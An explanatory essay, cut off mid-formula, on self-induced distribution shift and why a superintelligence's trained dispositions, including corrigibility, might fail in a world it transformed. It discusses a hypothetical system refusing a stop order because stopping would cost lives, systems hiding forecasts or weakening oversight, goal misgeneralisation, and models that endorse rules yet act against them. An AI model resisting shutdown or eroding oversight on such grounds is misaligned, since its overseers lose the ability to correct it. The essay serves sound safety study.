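# Self-induced distribution shift: how a superintelligence could change its world beyond what it was trained for

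## What it means for a system to cause its own distribution shift

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when an AI system's own outputs or actions change the situations it encounters. For example, a news recommender that sways its readers will later serve readers unlike the ones it learned from. In ordinary machine learning, this makes software harder to measure and maintain. In AI safety, it adds to a worry about very capable systems. People have evidence about how a trained system behaves only in circumstances that resemble its training, and a system that acts on the world can create different ones.

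### Training, policies and distributions

Engineers supply a machine-learning system with examples or a simulated world, together with a score, instead of writing its rules by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) until the score is high. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a policy as a function from states of the world to probabilities over actions. This is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems with rewards for the results of their actions. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$.

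A policy returns an output for every input, including inputs nobody anticipated. People who use one rely on its having a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as braking for pedestrians or stopping when told to. Training rewards the right behaviour in the cases it contains. Whether the tendency extends to other cases depends on what the algorithm learned, which can differ between two systems with identical training scores.

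The distribution of a system is the range of situations it meets and how often it meets each. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use, and it has two standard forms. For example, a program might sort newspaper articles into local and world news. If the newspaper drops its sports pages and doubles its politics coverage, the program receives a different mix of articles, but the correct label for each article is the same as before. This is covariate shift, in which $P(x)$, the distribution of inputs, changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of correct answers given an input, stays the same. If a newspaper in another city uses the program instead, the articles may be the same, but what counts as local depends on where the newspaper is, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out. This is concept shift,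 in which $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same.

Monitoring a system's inputs may catch covariate shift, because the inputs change. But it can miss concept shift, which can make the system's answers wrong even when the inputs look the same as before. For that reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, warns against taking comfort from familiar-looking inputs.

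The scheme fails when new inputs fall outside everything in the training data. The old $P(y \mid x)$ is undefined for those inputs, so it can't be compared with the new one, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measures of concept shift then become ill-defined. When a system moves into wholly new situations, the mathematics therefore can't determine whether the right answer has changed.

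### Shift with the system as its cause

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift, or ADS, for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. It contrasts ADS with external shift, which would happen even with no learner present. Its example of external shift is a crash-prediction algorithm that learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. A system therefore causes a shift only if the shift would not have occurred without it.

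Their news recommender fails that test, since without it the readers would have stayed as they were or changed in some other way. The recommender can produce both standard forms of shift. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, and this change in the user base is covariate shift. Reading a false story tends to make it seem more accurate, and presumably makes the reader more interested in similar stories. The resulting change in what the same person clicks on is concept shift.

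Either change may not look like a fault to the company running the recommender. Suppose half the readers are partisans, whose clicks the program predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, and half are moderates, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent. If moderates leave until partisans make up 80 percent of the audience, accuracy rises to 84 percent, even though the program is no better at predicting either group's clicks.

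Self-induced shift is not bad in itself, as Krueger and colleagues point out. They describe an alarm that alerts drivers to an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen. The data then contain fewer crashes, which is the purpose of the alarm. A case they take from medicine shows how such a shift can do harm. Hospital records showed that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia, because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital treated these patients more gently because a model estimated their risk as low, the model's predictions would also become false. Patients would suffer, which would defeat the model's purpose. In both cases, a prediction changes what people do, and this changes the data.

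The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its danger. A road network with hardly any crashes could be very different from the alarm's training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* finds no general rule that a greater distance between distributions means a greater risk of catastrophe. The risk depends on which features changed and whether the behaviour that keeps people safe relies on them.

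No one has to intend the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) introduces performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes it is about, with the example of a navigation system that tells drivers the fastest road out of a concert. When enough drivers take that road, it becomes congested.

Outside the textbook, self-induced and external shift usually arrive together. Seasons, new policies and market forces go on moving the data while a model's own influence is moving it too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution at time $t$ as a mixture:

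$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is data that respond to the model, $P_t$ is data the model does not affect, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on $P_t$. When $\alpha_t = 1$, the model has no effect on the data, and when $\alpha_t = 0$, all of the data come from a world responding to it. The formula is a simplification because real causes can amplify each other (a recession and a harsh lending model, for instance) instead of adding up in fixed proportions.

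### New states, a changed world, a changed system

The examples so far have mostly been predictors. An agent, which takes a series of actions to carry out a task, has more ways to change the situations it encounters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates distribution shift as especially difficult for agents for this reason. "It changed its own distribution" can describe three different events, which writers often confuse.

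An agent may reach new states of an unchanged world. For example, a cleaning robot that learned its job on the ground floor may go upstairs, where there are beds and wardrobes it has never had to clean around. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, are the same as in training, and only how often the agent visits each state has changed.

Some specialists would not call it distribution shift when an agent's own actions only bring it into unfamiliar situations. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the agent's experience: where it starts, how it observes, how its hardware executes the policy, how the world responds, or how the reward is produced. For example, obstacles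 that move one cell at every step change what the agent sees, but this isn't a shift. It would be a shift if they started moving two cells. This narrow definition is meant to stop researchers from claiming robustness to shift in general after testing only one kind. A broader definition that includes unfamiliar situations is better suited to asking whether an agent's disposition will persist, because unchanged mechanisms don't prepare a policy for a bedroom if it has never dealt with one.

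An agent may also change how the world works or how others in it behave, so that the same action in the same state has a different result. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) gives a simple example. Engineers record how other agents move around the one they control, compute a safety margin from the record, and build the margin into the controller. The other agents then react to the more cautious controller, so the record that the safety guarantee relied on no longer describes their behavior.

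The same thing could happen across a profession. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which junior radiologists train on AI annotations and come to read scans the way the AI does, while their seniors lose practice and catch fewer of its errors. Doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Trivedi and colleagues represent this by letting the environment's dynamics depend on the AI's policy, $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$. They expect individual people, institutions and rival algorithms all to adapt to the AI.

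Whether an agent has reached a new state or changed its world depends partly on what we include in the state $s$. If $s$ includes the radiologists' skills, their decline is another state that the agent has reached under fixed laws, but if $s$ leaves them out, the laws seem to have changed. Trivedi and colleagues note that the laws of physics may stay constant throughout. The distinction still matters because a robot that has wandered upstairs can usually come back down, whereas an agent that has changed what other people know how to do may be unable to undo the change.

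Finally, an agent may change itself or its successors through later training, when its outputs enter the data the next version learns from or influence the tests that version must pass. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) describes infrastructure in which training texts, tools, reward models and release tests change one another, so that one component's action alters the data another will face. Relatedly, Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

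An agent can reach new states and change the world without further training. *Artificial Id* (2026) observes that an agent with a fixed model still gathers memories, uses tools and alters the environment that supplies its later inputs. If the model keeps adapting, those experiences can also change the agent's drives. Its dispositions then change along with its situations, which may repair a mismatch between them or make it worse.

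Self-induced shift differs from adversarial shift, which *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines as someone else choosing inputs to make the system err. It also differs from ordinary drift, which would continue even if the system were switched off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a pandemic and a financial crisis as examples of such drift.

### Superintelligence and correction

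A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require it, at a minimum, to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They add that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it. It could therefore misjudge the results of its own actions.

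A system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The term comes from a paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. In its announcement, *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stresses that such a system cooperates even though a rational agent has default incentives to resist. In later work, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) extends the term to systems that actively help to keep people informed and in control, while Hudson narrows it to goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid updates arriving through designated channels.

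One reason Hudson gives for wanting such updates is that an agent may learn a goal that looks right in training but generalises wrongly outside it. Corrigibility is thus a fallback for when some other disposition fails under distribution shift. But corrigibility is also a disposition, and if it comes from training, it can fail under shift too.

The problem may grow with capability. Trivedi and colleagues argue, from theory rather than measurement, that a weak system provokes only small adaptations in the people and programs around it, while a stronger one exploits existing patterns more thoroughly, gives others more reason to adapt, and so causes sharper changes. Genewein and colleagues reply that general intelligence, when measured over all computable tasks, already includes skill in changing and cooperative environments, though they grant that building a cooperative superintelligence would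 in practice take careful training and testing. Their reply is about ability, but a system could be competent in a world it had transformed and still act there on tendencies that nobody had shaped for such a world.

Snow on the road is a shift with $\alpha_t$ close to 1. A news recommender changes its readers, but so do families, schools and rival outlets. What happens to a system's dispositions, including corrigibility, when the system causing the shift is the strongest force acting on the world and $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero?

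## The argument that a superintelligence would outrun its own training

Suppose a government asks a superintelligence to end disease and scarcity. The system is loyal, as far as anyone can tell. In every test its developers ran, it followed orders, avoided harm and stopped when an overseer told it to. Within a few years it has cured cancer and malaria, slowed ageing, and made food, housing and energy nearly free, all without breaking a rule or deceiving anyone.

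The health ministry that gave the order has changed. Its younger doctors have never treated a patient without the system, and it no longer has to choose between paying for hospitals and paying for vaccines. A minister who dislikes these changes orders the system to stop. In training, obeying a stop order meant losing a few minutes of work, but obeying this one would cut off the medicine that keeps several hundred million people alive. The system's training contained no order like this, so nobody can say what it will do.

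The general argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Even while doing permitted tasks, a superintelligence would change technology, institutions and people far beyond anything in its training.
2. Some of these changes would touch features of the world that its safe dispositions depend on.
3. Trained dispositions are unreliable when such features change.
4. Feedback from people would not repair the failures in time.

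If all four claims are true, a system that behaved safely throughout its training would probably behave unsafely at some point in a world it had changed. Whether feedback could arrive in time depends on what has happened to the people who give it, and on whether retraining still works in that world. A further claim, which the argument doesn't need, is that the system may gain from causing the shift. For instance, patients it has cured will probably rate it generously, and an overseer who can't follow its work can't mark it down. If this claim is true, the changes will tend to weaken oversight.

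Leon Lang combined most of these ideas in a 2022 essay for newcomers to AI safety. He reasoned that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would act with more autonomy and produce most of the world's innovation, and that both would lead it into situations unlike its training data. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, from the same year, describes a scenario in which many copies of an AI called Alex advance technology. People keep rewarding Alex based on whether things seem to be going well, but they understand and control less and less of what it does as it transforms the world.

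Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the related claim that a superintelligence would constantly meet unfamiliar situations simply because it is more intelligent and has more options. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suspects that they also have in mind powerful AI's effect on the world, which could cause a large shift by itself. He adds that much depends on whether developers can keep training the system on inputs that reflect the changes.

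### How far the world would move

For the task in the example, the first premise is close to true by definition. As Carlsmith points out in an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, nobody can collect data from a world with a cure for cancer before there is a cure. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, argues more generally that because the world keeps changing, an agent may eventually face a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it, and that they could not have covered however thorough they were.

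The side effects of the cure would also be unfamiliar. Trivedi and colleagues expect people, institutions and rival algorithms to adapt to an AI, and all three would have reason to adapt to a world without disease. Fewer people would train as nurses, and many would plan for a working life of eighty years. Legislatures would rewrite pension and inheritance law. Other companies would retrain the AI systems that set insurance premiums or trade shares in drug makers on the new data. The superintelligence could cause all of this without intending to. Trivedi and colleagues think the general kinds of reaction are predictable, though the details are uncertain.

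The premise depends on what people permit. A superintelligence that only checked mathematical proofs would change the world more slowly, and its developers could try to restrict it to such work. Carlsmith agrees that narrow use shrinks the range of situations in which a system has to be safe. But narrow use also gives up most of what people would want a superintelligence for, including the end to disease that the government in the example wanted.

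### What an order, a harm and an overseer would become

A large change does no damage if the system's good behaviour never relied on the thing that changed. Carlsmith gives a deliberately silly example. Developers train an AI to do its tasks without pressing a button that would give it more computing power, which is tempting because extra computing power helps with almost everything. The AI has never dealt with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. It will almost certainly still leave the button alone when it first meets one, because that behaviour doesn't depend on which team anyone supports. The developers can test this beforehand by leaving fans of other teams out of training and then checking whether the AI presses the button when it meets them.

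The example of ending disease and scarcity is harder to dismiss. A superintelligence's loyalty depends on what counts as an order, a harm and an overseer, and completing this task would change what counts as each.

In training, orders come from people whose wants the system did not shape. After the cures, many people let an AI assistant write their requests, and what they request reflects years of living with the system. Trivedi and colleagues observe that when a system's operation forms people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. An order that looks exactly like one in the training data may now be partly the result of the system's own influence.

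Harm in the training data is mostly injury, illness, theft and death. Once these are rare, the difficult cases are of other kinds, such as whether it is a harm to let a man refuse a treatment for ageing, or to leave a whole profession with nothing to do. Plaut gives a smaller example, in which a robot learns to make coffee on counters that hold only mugs and ingredients, then encounters a vase in the way. The robot's training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Its designers could add vases to the data, but they can't add everything, especially objects that don't exist yet.

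Finally, an overseer is someone who understands the work well enough to object to it and can manage if it stops. The minister still has her title and the stop button, but she no longer understands the work that well and could not manage without it. Trivedi and colleagues similarly distinguish formal authority to intervene from the skills, information and attention needed to exercise it effectively.

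The system's own concepts may also change, which Carlsmith lists among the possible problems for corrigibility. If an AI's concept of lying is tied to one picture of the world, and the AI then adopts a very different picture, as physicists did when they moved from Newtonian to quantum mechanics, the old concept may no longer apply in the same way. A system that does decades of biology research in a month could easily change its concept of disease, and with it its concept of what it means to hurt somebody.

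The second premise is therefore very plausible for this task. Whether it holds for narrower tasks is an open and difficult question, because nobody can yet tell from a system's parameters which features of the world its good behaviour depends on.

### What is different about a shift the system causes

Snow changes the driving conditions for a self-driving car no matter how capable the car is. A shift that a system causes itself, however, tends to grow with the system's ability. This happens through what Trivedi and colleagues call the self-undermining property, in which the harder a system exploits past patterns, the sooner they become obsolete. Greater ability normally helps a system cope with change, but here it also causes the change.

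No one can sample the shift before deployment, either. Engineers who worry about snow can test their car in Norway, but a medical superintelligence can't be tested in the world that exists after its own success. No one can observe what happens when such a system operates at scale, among people who know it exists, until it is operating that way.

Developers could train on invented futures instead. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the chance arises, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent reasoner. Carlsmith similarly doubts that fake tests would work, because situations that arise from large amounts of technological progress may be much harder to fake than to recognise as fake. He also expects fewer tests to be safe as systems improve. For example,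 a sufficiently persuasive system might be dangerous to talk to at length.

A superintelligence could partly foresee the shift it was about to cause and choose among several possible shifts, whereas a car can't choose the weather. For example, it might be able to end malaria with either a vaccine that nurses give in existing clinics or an implant that people fit at home. The implant would work faster but lead the clinics to close. Its choice would affect how unfamiliar its later situations are and whether anyone is left who can check its medical work.

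### Whether foresight could keep the world familiar

The strongest objection to the argument rests on that freedom of choice. A system that can transform the world must be good at predicting what its actions will do, or its plans would fail. So it can see that the implant would close the clinics, that the ministry would then lose the doctors who can judge the system's work, and that the system would be acting in conditions nobody prepared it for. If it is loyal, it will choose the vaccine. In general, a loyal system will steer towards futures in which its training still applies, and so make the first premise false.

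Trivedi and colleagues reply that such foresight has limits. The first is novelty, because machine learning finds patterns in past data and there is no past data from a world containing this system. This argument is persuasive for a program that only extrapolates, but a superintelligence could presumably also reason from causes. Engineers landed people on the moon without an earlier landing to learn from. Their task was easier in one respect, though, because the moon didn't react to their plans as the world could react to a superintelligence's.

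People react to plans, a problem called reflexivity. Suppose the system forecasts that a third of nurses will leave the profession within five years. If the forecast gets out, nurses may leave sooner, or their union may demand a ban on implants. The forecast would then help cause the outcome it was meant to predict. The system could look for a forecast that would remain true after people responded to it. It could also keep its forecasts secret, but then its overseers would know less about where it was taking them.

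The number of interacting actors is a further obstacle. Billions of people with different beliefs and aims, thousands of institutions and many other algorithms would all adjust to the system and to one another, and their joint behaviour is too complex to compute. The usual shortcut is to treat everyone else as a fixed part of the environment, but this ignores how they react.

These limits rule out perfect foresight, but not the lesser foresight that the objection needs. A city can keep traffic below 50 kilometres an hour without predicting any driver's route, and a system might likewise keep clinics open and doctors in practice without forecasting what each nurse will do. But it would have to hold steady the features that its good behaviour relies on, and the system and its developers may not know which ones those are. The reply from reflexivity and numbers is also much stronger if the other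 actors include AI systems of similar ability, since those could change course as fast as the system could predict them.

Trivedi and colleagues have a second reply, which would apply even to a perfect forecaster. In an open society, the people affected by a major decision must be able to contest it, and a decision that bypasses them lacks legitimacy even when it is correct. Keeping the world familiar would require many such decisions. The system would have to withhold the implant from people who wanted it and discourage nurses from leaving jobs they no longer liked. This would be acceptable if its overseers had asked for it after a public debate, but a system that did it on its own initiative, to protect its own reliability, would already be taking a kind of control that a corrigible system should not take.

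### Knowing what will happen and staying well disposed

Even if the system foresees everything that matters, it might not behave well when the time comes. A doctor can predict that she will be short-tempered at the end of a thirty-hour shift, but predicting it doesn't make her patient.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) is an early source for the view that a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions further than its alignment, which is its tendency to pursue what people want from it. One argument for this view is that errors in a system's capabilities cause failures, which give it reason to correct them. If the system in the example is wrong about how a protein folds, its drug fails, patients stay ill, and it has good reason to look for the mistake. But if it has a slightly wrong idea of consent, the drug still works and no experiment fails. The system might notice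 that its idea differs from ours, but whether it tries to correct the difference depends on the values it already has.

Training has the same asymmetry. General ability improves the score on nearly any task, so even badly designed training tends to produce it, while good values improve the score only where someone has designed feedback to reward them specifically. Careless feedback can reward other behaviour instead, such as flattery that graders enjoy.

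The view is contested. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, lists Beren Millidge's 2024 post *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* among the dissenting posts. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, but he notes that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early, from their pretraining text, and that present models behave fairly well on many inputs unlike those in their alignment training. He complains that people who treat every misbehaving chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard rarely treat the well-behaved ones as evidence that it is easy. A corrigible system would also accept correction of its values, but only if its corrigibility survived the shift.

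The asymmetry is a good answer to the foresight objection. Foresight is a capability, so it is still tested against real outcomes, but nothing comparable tests loyalty once people can no longer judge the work. Loyalty wouldn't necessarily decay without correction. It may also stay exactly as it was, and the danger then is that it no longer suits the changed world.

Foresight may also fail to help because an obedient system could foresee the problem and act anyway. Carlsmith thinks an ideally obedient system should take only actions that follow its instructions, even when obeying now will predictably cause it to stop obeying later. His example is an instruction that leads to the system's own shutdown. A system that instead maximised its obedience over time would have a motive to stay switched on. Carlsmith's design is safer in that respect, but in the disease case the loyal system could predict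 that its success would weaken its loyalty and still go ahead because the ministry had told it to.

The ministry might close this gap with a standing instruction to give warning before any step that would leave people less able to check the system's work. Because the duty to warn applies in the present, a system that just follows instructions would carry it out. Plaut recommends something similar, training agents to recognise when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation and to ask for help. Both remedies need someone who can still judge the right answer, so they are most useful early on, before the doctors have fallen out of practice.

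### How trained dispositions fare when motives come apart

The third premise, that trained dispositions are unreliable when the features they depend on change, is the easiest to test by experiment. A well-known demonstration from 2022 used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent kept its skill at jumping gaps and dodging enemies but pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to the right-hand wall.

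Plaut and his collaborators later let a CoinRun agent hand over to an expert when it was unsure. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules worked best. One was to ask when no action stood out as clearly right. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that an agent stuck for a long time would probably have asked. Plaut suspects the standard methods failed because a small yellow object in a new place was such a slight change. A change in what counts as an order could be just as hard to detect, since the messages might look the same as before.

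CoinRun agents are tiny and learn only from the game, whereas language models start with a broad knowledge of human ideas. Some developers hope to use that knowledge to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. In a technique called alignment midtraining, they train a model on many documents about the principles it should follow, after its general training on text but before it learns specific tasks from examples. They hope that if the model absorbs the reasons for its behaviour, it will act well in cases that no example covers.

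In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either hire the cheapest crew or obey a charter for choosing among qualified crews by fairness, starting with whichever has had the fewest runs that year. The charter never mentions cost. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked assignments in which the fair crew was always also the cheapest, so the examples fit both motives. They tested the model on assignments where the two motives led to different crews.

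The midtraining influenced the model's choices, but changing a few of the later examples weakened that influence. The model initially chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time. A second model, which had read about profit-seeking clerks before receiving the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases in which the clerk passed over the charter's crew for the cheapest. The first model's rate of choosing the charter's crew fell to 13 percent. With the opposite replacement, the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell to 46 percent.

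The change hardly showed in conversation. The charter model's answers showed knowledge of the rules, discussed them and endorsed them about as often whether or not it had seen the 164 examples. In a related experiment, a different model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then settled on the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether that model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them, but in either case a model's account of its principles was a poor guide to its choices.

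They also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had read about but never seen in its fine-tuning examples, which is closer to what it would have to do in a transformed world. All the examples now followed the charter, but they covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five fully. On the other two, it complied 53 percent of the time with midtraining on the charter and 19 percent without. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two clauses in general terms, without stories of clerks applying them. In a second setting, a made-up programming language, the models used rules missing from the examples less as fine-tuning went on.

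These results support the third premise, with some reservations. The setting is simple, the study covers few families of models, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once. They expect frontier companies to have better methods than the published ones they copied. The models were also far weaker than a superintelligence, and none had changed its own world. The structure of the problem probably does carry over. As long as two motives lead to the same action, no one can tell from good behaviour which one the system is acting on, and a small amount of stray data may determine which it is without anyone noticing. In the disease example, obeying a stop order never conflicted with preventing harm during training, when stopping did no harm, but the system's own success has since brought the two into conflict.

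### How reliable a disposition has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn high scores. Carlsmith finds this plausible, but says it shows only that a system will behave strangely on some inputs. People need the system not to go rogue, by seizing power or resisting shutdown for instance, in the situations it actually meets where going rogue could succeed. They don't need this to hold in every conceivable world, though Carlsmith thinks pessimists often argue as if they did.

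He compares this with an image classifier. Its concept of "cat" may differ from ours, and it may be fooled by images that would never deceive a person, yet it can still label nearly every real cat correctly, including cats unlike those in its training data. Or suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in a few odd cases. If none of those cases comes up where it matters, schmonesty is good enough. Even a failure need not be a disaster, because an AI that stops following instructions may just do something weird.

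Carlsmith doesn't present this as a reason to relax. He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only on inputs where a failure is survivable, but they need it to behave well on inputs where a failure might not be survivable. Sometimes that is easy. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. It is harder with advanced AI because people may be unable to evaluate what the system does even on safe inputs, can't see how it reasons, and may face a system that behaves well in tests in order to mislead them.

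Carlsmith's position shows that the four-premise argument needs a fifth premise to conclude that a superintelligence would be catastrophic, namely that at least some of its failures would be of the dangerous kind. The stop order suggests how such a failure could happen without alien drives. A system that refuses to stop because hundreds of millions of people would die if it did has a motive most of us share, but by refusing it has put itself beyond correction.

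Self-caused shift in turn creates a difficulty for his position. When a system transforms the world, "the dangerous inputs it actually meets" depend on what the system does, so developers can't prepare for them as a fixed list. A system that cares about schmonesty would have some control over whether the odd cases that separate honesty from schmonesty ever come up.

Carlsmith's best answer is to proceed in short stages. He rejects the picture of one AI whose good behaviour must survive all the way to vast superintelligence. Each generation of AI has to be safe only during its own stage, and can then help people prepare the next. He would also have developers test each more capable version thoroughly before giving it options it might abuse. In his later essay, he adds that developers might keep training a system on a random sample of its real work, so that dangerous situations might look no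 different from the ones it was learning from.

In the example, this would mean curing one disease, seeing how the cure had changed clinics, laws and people's expectations, and retraining the system on the results before permitting the next cure. This replaces one enormous shift with many small ones, but it is slower, and people would die during the delay. It also relies on the fourth premise being false at every stage, since people must still be able to judge the retrained system, and the system's influence must not have distorted the data. Even then, Carlsmith suspects that some element of stepping into the unknown would remain.

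## How an agent's small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations

The government's superintelligence leaves its training distribution by changing clinics, laws and professions. An agent can also leave its training distribution by making small mistakes, even if the world's rules stay the same. Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a careful human driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. If the car then steers slightly too far to the left, its camera shows the road from an angle that rarely appears in the recordings. Its next choice is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a second error would take it closer to the edge of the road.

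The car learned by imitation, so training scored it on how well it predicted an expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. Machine learning usually assumes that a system will be tested on the same distribution it was trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because the policy's actions affect which situations it meets next. A policy may agree with the expert 99.9 percent of the time on the recordings, but this figure doesn't measure how it acts in situations that only its own mistakes would lead to.

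### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ in situations the expert visits, and let $J$ be a policy's expected total cost. Ross and Bagnell proved that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

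One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can err, which makes the probability of at least one error at most $T\varepsilon$. The other comes from how long the damage can last. After its first error, the learner may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where $\varepsilon$ no longer describes its behaviour. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step. Since an error has probability at most $T\varepsilon$ and leads to a loss of at most $T$, it adds at most $T^2\varepsilon$ to the expected loss.

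For example, take an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 1,000 steps, and suppose the learner never recovers from its first error. The probability that it is off course at step $t$ is $1 - 0.999^t$, so the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\left(1-0.999^t\right) \approx 368$$

A learner that recovers at once from every error spends only $T\varepsilon = 1$ step off course on average. Both learners score 99.9 percent on the expert's recordings, so no one can tell them apart by that score.

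The quadratic growth is easiest to see in shorter tasks. A learner that never recovers loses about 5 steps in a task of 100 and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. In very long tasks the growth must slow, because a learner can't lose more than $T$ steps in a task of $T$ steps.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

More recordings of good driving may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of times the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle,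 so the learner never saw anyone get unstuck. It sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there.

Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

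The data gradually fill up with the learner's typical mistakes and the expert's correction for each. After 15 rounds of about one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which slowly mixed learned policies into the expert's, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger also comes with a better guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of its policies satisfies

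$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations that came up over $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. How fast the extra cost grows depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If a wrong action does damage that even the expert can't undo, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of $T$. DAgger can therefore teach a learner to recover only from mistakes that can be undone.

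DAgger also needs an expert who can correct the policy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. But *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control of a robot keeps switching between the policy and a person, the robot oscillates and the person struggles to give useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

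The learner also has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them. This requirement is easy to overlook in a video game. In Super Tux Kart, mistakes did no harm because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

### When plain imitation is enough

Even without DAgger, the learner's extra loss doesn't have to grow with the square of the run's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares whole runs of a task instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the two are in the same situations. The probability that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's path or the learner's. The learner's average extra loss is at most this probability times $R$, the largest possible loss over a whole run.

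Foster and colleagues then showed that this probability needn't rise with the length of the run. They considered a learner that trains with logarithmic loss, the usual score for language models, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. After $n$ recorded runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

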